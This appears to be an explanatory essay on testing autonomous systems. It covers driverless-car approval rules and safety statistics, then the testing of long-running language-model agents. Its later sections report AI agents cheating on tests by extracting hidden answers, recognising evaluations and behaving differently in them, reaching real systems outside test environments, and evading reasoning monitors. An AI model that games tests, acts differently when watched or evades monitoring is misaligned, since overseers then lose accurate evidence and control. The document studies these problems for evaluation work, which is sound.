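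The definition of the small object is a weak point because the manufacturer specifies the object's size. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, so a system that can't detect a crawling toddler could pass with a larger object unless the authority challenges the manufacturer's choice.

Harel and colleagues asked whether a parking robot would notice a child on the back seat. The European Commission rules require a parking system that isn't meant to carry occupants to operate only when no person or animal is inside the car. The rules are less clear about a pet asleep under the car. Testers place a small object around the stationary car to check whether it will start, but the object represents a road user, not a pet.

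### California and the US military

California issues permits in three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public service. In April 2025, its Department of Motor Vehicles proposed adding a safety case to this process and requiring a minimum test distance before moving from one stage to the next, 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Developers can use simulation to support the safety case, but simulated miles can't count toward these minimums.

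The minimum distances have little statistical value. If a car drives 50,000 miles without an injury crash, its operator can be 95 per cent confident only that such crashes happen less than once in about 17,000 miles. RAND's figure for human drivers is one reported injury in 1.3 million miles. The test miles are more useful for finding ordinary problems, such as trouble with local road markings, and for checking whether the simulator represents the test streets correctly. Most of the evidence about injuries has to come from the safety case, road data from elsewhere and reports from vehicles in service.

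The American armed forces have no general equivalent of vehicle type approval for autonomous systems. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government test teams but is not a directive. It covers military systems that act physically on land, in water, in the air or in space, but not software that only advises people.

The guidebook recommends extensive simulation within a sequence that also includes live, virtual and constructive testing. In live tests, real people use real equipment. In virtual tests, real people operate simulated equipment, and in constructive tests, the people are simulated too. A test team could try an autonomous boat against thousands of simulated opponents, then against a few human players at consoles, and finally at sea. The data from each stage should help the team validate the models it used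 earlier.

Test teams then collect the results in an assurance case, a broader version of a safety case. The guidebook also recommends run-time assurance, including monitors like those in the Simplex pattern, and further testing after the military has accepted a system. One reason for these measures is that components nobody can inspect have what the Department of Defense calls "unknown performance in untested scenarios". Another is that requirements are often incomplete, inconsistent or impossible to test. Simulation can't fix a bad requirement, although a failed attempt to write an oracle for it may expose the problem early.

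### Approval as a continuing experiment

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, objects that European approval under Regulation 2022/1426 never resolves the uncertainty about how a driverless vehicle will behave. Officials limit where the vehicle may drive, test its overall behaviour in selected scenarios and monitor it after it goes on sale. In his view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects of a laboratory that keeps expanding.

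Developers cannot demonstrate before deployment that a system meets a target of one death in 10 million hours, so some of the evidence has to come from vehicles already on the road. Even supporters of the new rules accept that approval leaves questions open. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the UN regulations but describes them as the start of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology.

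Whether the possibility that tests missed a danger is a good reason to withhold approval depends partly on how much harm the cars could do before somebody stops them. Suppose a new driverless car looks as safe as a human driver in every test but injures people ten times as often. RAND puts the human rate at 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, so the car would cause 7.7 per million miles. If the manufacturer released 1,500 cars at once and each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cause about 580 reported injuries in the first year.

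Now suppose the authority first allows a million miles in total, and suspends the permit at the fourth injury. The dangerous car has about a 95 per cent chance of being suspended, after injuring four people instead of 580. A car as safe as a human driver would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being suspended. The main argument for staged deployment is that a small fleet can expose a large error in the safety case while few people are at risk.

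The argument is much weaker for deaths. A car that killed people ten times as often as human drivers do would have only a 10 per cent chance of causing a death in the first million miles. The authority would need about 27 million miles to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Near misses and hard braking can give an earlier warning, but only if they have the same causes as fatal crashes.

Staged deployment also doesn't secure the consent of pedestrians, who can't opt out of the risk as passengers can. New human drivers put strangers at risk too, and delaying a car that is safer than those drivers leads to avoidable deaths. Those are reasons to allow a trial, but people living nearby are still entitled to know about it, to see the crash reports and to have an authority that can end it. A major software update should also send a fleet back to an earlier stage, because neighbours who accepted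 the old version haven't had any evidence about the new one.

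## Testing general-purpose software agents that work for hours

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model uses tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account to pursue a goal. A user might ask it to find out why a shop's payment page keeps failing and fix the problem. The agent reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and chooses its next step, perhaps several hundred times over several hours. The agent and its environment form a closed loop, as a car and its surroundings do in a driving simulator, but the cases to test are much harder to describe.

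### Free text instead of parameters

The delivery robot's street crossing had 20 parameters, but there is no agreed list of parameters for an agent's input, which is free text and includes whatever the agent finds in files and on web pages. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 possible 20-word instructions. Most are nonsense, but discarding those doesn't produce a usable list of the rest.

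Similar wording is also a poor guide to similar behaviour. "Delete the old backups" and "Don't delete the old backups" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. An engineer who knows a car's stopping distance at 50 and 51 km/h can infer it for speeds in between, but a tester can't interpolate between an agent's responses to two sentences.

Written rules help engineers choose what to test. If an airline allows refunds within 24 hours of booking, an engineer can test requests made after 23 and 25 hours. *AdaT²* (2026) describes a way to generate tests on both sides of such boundaries for conversational agents. But this covers only written rules, and an agent that gets a payment page working by switching off the page's fraud checks may not break any of them.

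Judging whether a run passed, known as the oracle problem, is also hard for these agents. A program can check whether a broken payment page works again, but a person or another model usually has to read what the agent did to decide whether the repair is acceptable.

### Too few long tasks

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has the best-known collection of long tests for agents. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled contractors do most of the tasks first, and a task's length is the average time of their successful attempts. An agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time, which is called the agent's 50 per cent time horizon.

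The time horizon measures ability rather than safety. But a safety test for day-long work would also need day-long tasks and a reliable way to grade them, and both are scarce.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR called the larger suite "nearly saturated". In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

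Six attempts at each of five tasks make 30 runs, but these provide much less information than 30 independent runs because repeated attempts at the same task often have the same outcome. On tasks of about two hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Even if an agent solved all five of the longest tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could be as low as 55 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The uncertainty was already large before agents reached 16 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

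Grading can add even more uncertainty, because an agent with access to the test computer can sometimes exploit a mistake in its oracle, which a braking controller can't do. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating, and METR considers neither figure reliable.

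More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. *METR introduces a new metric*, an article in The Decoder, describes a separate study in which METR assumed that human work costs $150 an hour and let agents spend up to $10,000 per run. At that rate, having three people do a 40-hour task costs $18,000, and a hundred such tasks cost $1.8 million. Showing that an agent fails in fewer than 1 per cent of cases takes about 300 runs without a failure, which could cost $3 million at $10,000 each. At the same price, the 3 million runs that the robot's team used for its one-in-a-million limit would cost $30 billion.

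The shortage of long tasks matters more because performance on short tasks does not reliably predict performance on long ones. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

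### Newer figures, and real work

Early in 2026, a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues might struggle to create software tasks long enough to keep measuring agents through the end of the year. In November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

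The exact time horizons are still uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler, reanalysed METR's data and found that the horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times are off by as much as people differ from one another. The rate at which horizons double is much more certain, changing by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

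METR also added open-ended tasks that no program can grade. In one, agents designed new tests for AI systems and METR's staff judged the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this work. METR's bar is therefore presumably lower than "useful".

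Success on tidy test tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks inside the company without help. In October 2026, they succeeded on 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and on 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent. This progress is rapid, but the agents are still far from succeeding on half of all week-long tasks.

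Part of the gap arises because METR times contractors who are new to each task, and they take longer than someone who knows the code. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam estimates horizons at 80 per cent success of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and nine minutes for Google's. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam accepts that familiarity could explain a factor of up to ten, which would leave a factor of three or four for messier tasks and all other causes. The ratios are rough, partly because his OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear instructions and broken tools.

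The mix of tasks matters as much as it did for the robot in the rain. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. A test with equal numbers of both would show a success rate of 52 per cent, but a team should expect about 30 per cent if nine-tenths of its tasks involve writing serving code and the rest involve monitoring.

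### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Some failures are so rare that a test of a few thousand requests will probably miss them, yet a popular model answers billions of requests a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a small test. Unlike importance sampling, which changes which cases the tester runs, their method keeps the natural mix of cases. It gets more information from each case by measuring how likely a request is to cause the behaviour instead of recording a pass or a fail.

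1. Collect requests of the kind the model will receive in use, for example 1,000 attempts to obtain instructions for making a poison gas.
2. For each request, find the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a random answer shows the behaviour. For one fixed harmful sentence, the model's own word probabilities give p in a single pass. If many different answers would count, the tester has to sample hundreds of answers and count.
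3. Convert each probability into a score, s = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p, but it spreads out the tiny probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, work out the share of requests that score at least as high, and fit the line ln(share) = a × s + b.
5. Extend the line to the size of the deployment. For 100,000 requests, read off the score that one request in 100,000 should reach, and convert it back into a probability.

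The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many distributions, points plotted this way approach a line at the far end.

Suppose the tenth most dangerous of 1,000 test requests has a 10^−8 probability of eliciting the behavior being tested for, and the most dangerous has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent halves between the one-in-100 request and the one-in-1,000 request. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, the most dangerous of 10,000 will have a probability of 10^−2. The most dangerous of 100,000 requests in deployment will elicit the behavior one time in ten, even though no tested request does so more than once in 10,000 tries.

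The risk can also come from many weak requests together. The chance that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 requests has a probability of one in 100,000, this comes to 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four versions of Anthropic's Claude, with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 requests and checked it against a much larger set. In a second experiment, they varied the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play, and forecast how often it would pick a harmful option in multiple-choice questions, such as one that increased its own power. The table converts their average errors into factors, so 10 means a forecast was typically ten times too high or too low. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead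 of a line to the top ten.

| Forecast | Fit to the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst request | 50 | 250 |
| Share of requests above a threshold, from 1,000 requests | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 requests | 20 | 320 |
| Share of standing instructions that lead to a harmful choice | 11 | 13,000 |

The forecasts can be useful despite an error factor of 50, which comes from a minority of very bad forecasts. For the worst request, 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average absolute difference was below 0.02, because the error factors are largest where the probabilities are tiny. A team deciding whether to release a model should worry most about underestimates, and the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve.

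A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse by counting any answer with a telltale keyword as harmful. Forecasts for the worst request were off by a factor of only 1.5, and they were right 75 per cent of the time about whether its probability of getting a harmful answer would exceed one half.

The method assumes that requests in use come from the same distribution as the test requests. This assumption fails when attackers adapt to the model's answers or customers find new uses for the model. The forecasts also depend on ten points, so a different sample of 1,000 requests can give quite a different line. Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations of at most about three orders of magnitude. They think the line would extend to billions of requests, but nobody has verified that.

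The line can also miss a failure that has a separate cause. Suppose one request in 50,000 contains an odd phrase that always triggers the behaviour. A sample of 1,000 requests has a 2 per cent chance of including the phrase, and the other requests contain no evidence of it, as with the gap at 53.5 km/h in the braking software's table.

Cost is the main obstacle to testing agents that work for hours. A harmful series of actions has no fixed wording, so the shortcut in the second step doesn't apply, and the tester has to repeat whole runs. A hundred runs of each of 1,000 tasks would cost $1 million even at $10 a run. The published results cover single answers and multiple-choice questions, so they are encouraging for chatbots but only a starting point for agents.

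### One model testing another

Automated auditing reduces the human work by having one language model hold test conversations with another. *ANCHOR* (2026) summarises how this works in Petri, a tool from 2025:

1. A researcher writes down a suspicion, for example that the agent will hide its own mistakes.
2. An auditor model invents a situation in which this could happen, such as a bookkeeping job where a file goes missing.
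3. When the agent tries to use a tool, the auditor makes up a plausible result, so no real file is at risk.
4. The auditor continues the conversation and adapts to what the agent does.

A judge model then scores the transcript, and people read the worst ones. A related tool, Bloom, concentrates on one behaviour at a time.

To measure how well this kind of testing works, Anthropic researchers planted an unusual behaviour in each of ten systems for *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). An auditing agent that held many conversations in parallel found seven of the ten behaviours. With so few systems, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident during training. As with falsification, an audit that finds nothing sets no upper limit on the failure rate.

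The judge is a test oracle, so it needs testing too. *AdaT²* had a human expert label 60 generated tests and 37 runs of an agent to compare with its auditor model's judgments. Thirty of the runs had passed. Even if the expert agreed with all 30, up to about 10 per cent of passes could still hide a fault.

### When the agent recognises the test

All these methods depend on an agent behaving the same way in a test as in use. Even conventional software can violate this assumption. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full pollution controls only then. A language model can detect tests and behave differently in them without being programmed to. Its training data include descriptions of AI tests, so it may recognize one from details such as an invented company with a suspiciously unguarded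 password. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

More runs don't remove the bias. Suppose an agent misuses its access in a fraction p of real tasks but never in a test it recognises, and that it recognises a fraction r of tests. Testers then see failures at a rate of only (1 − r) × p. After n runs without a failure, the 95 per cent limit on the real failure rate is

3/(n × (1 − r))

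For 3 million runs, the limit is one in a million if the agent recognises no tests and one in 100,000 if it recognises 90 per cent of them. If it recognises them all, there is no limit, however large n is. Even this formula is optimistic, because it assumes that the tests the agent fails to recognise are as demanding as the rest, and the most tempting situations may well be the easiest to recognise.

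Researchers usually estimate r from how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental OpenAI training run. They also found evidence that recognising a test made a model less likely to act covertly, for example by withholding information, so tests may understate how often it would do so in real use.

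Newer models seem to show more of this. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than for GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without mentioning it. If so, counting written remarks gives too low a value for r, and a fall in the count could mean only that the model had stopped writing them.

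Making tests more realistic should help, because copies of real tasks are harder to recognise than invented ones, and real tools are more convincing than results that an auditor makes up. But a realistic test can itself cause harm. In 2026, agents under test reached real systems outside their test environments. Unlike a simulated car, which can't leave the simulator, an agent can run commands on any computer it can reach.

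Teams can also collect evidence while an agent does real work, when there is no test for it to recognise. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among incoming requests as an early warning, which would also reduce the problem of requests changing over time. Some run-time monitors read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, but they work only as long as the reasoning reveals what the agent is about to do. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.
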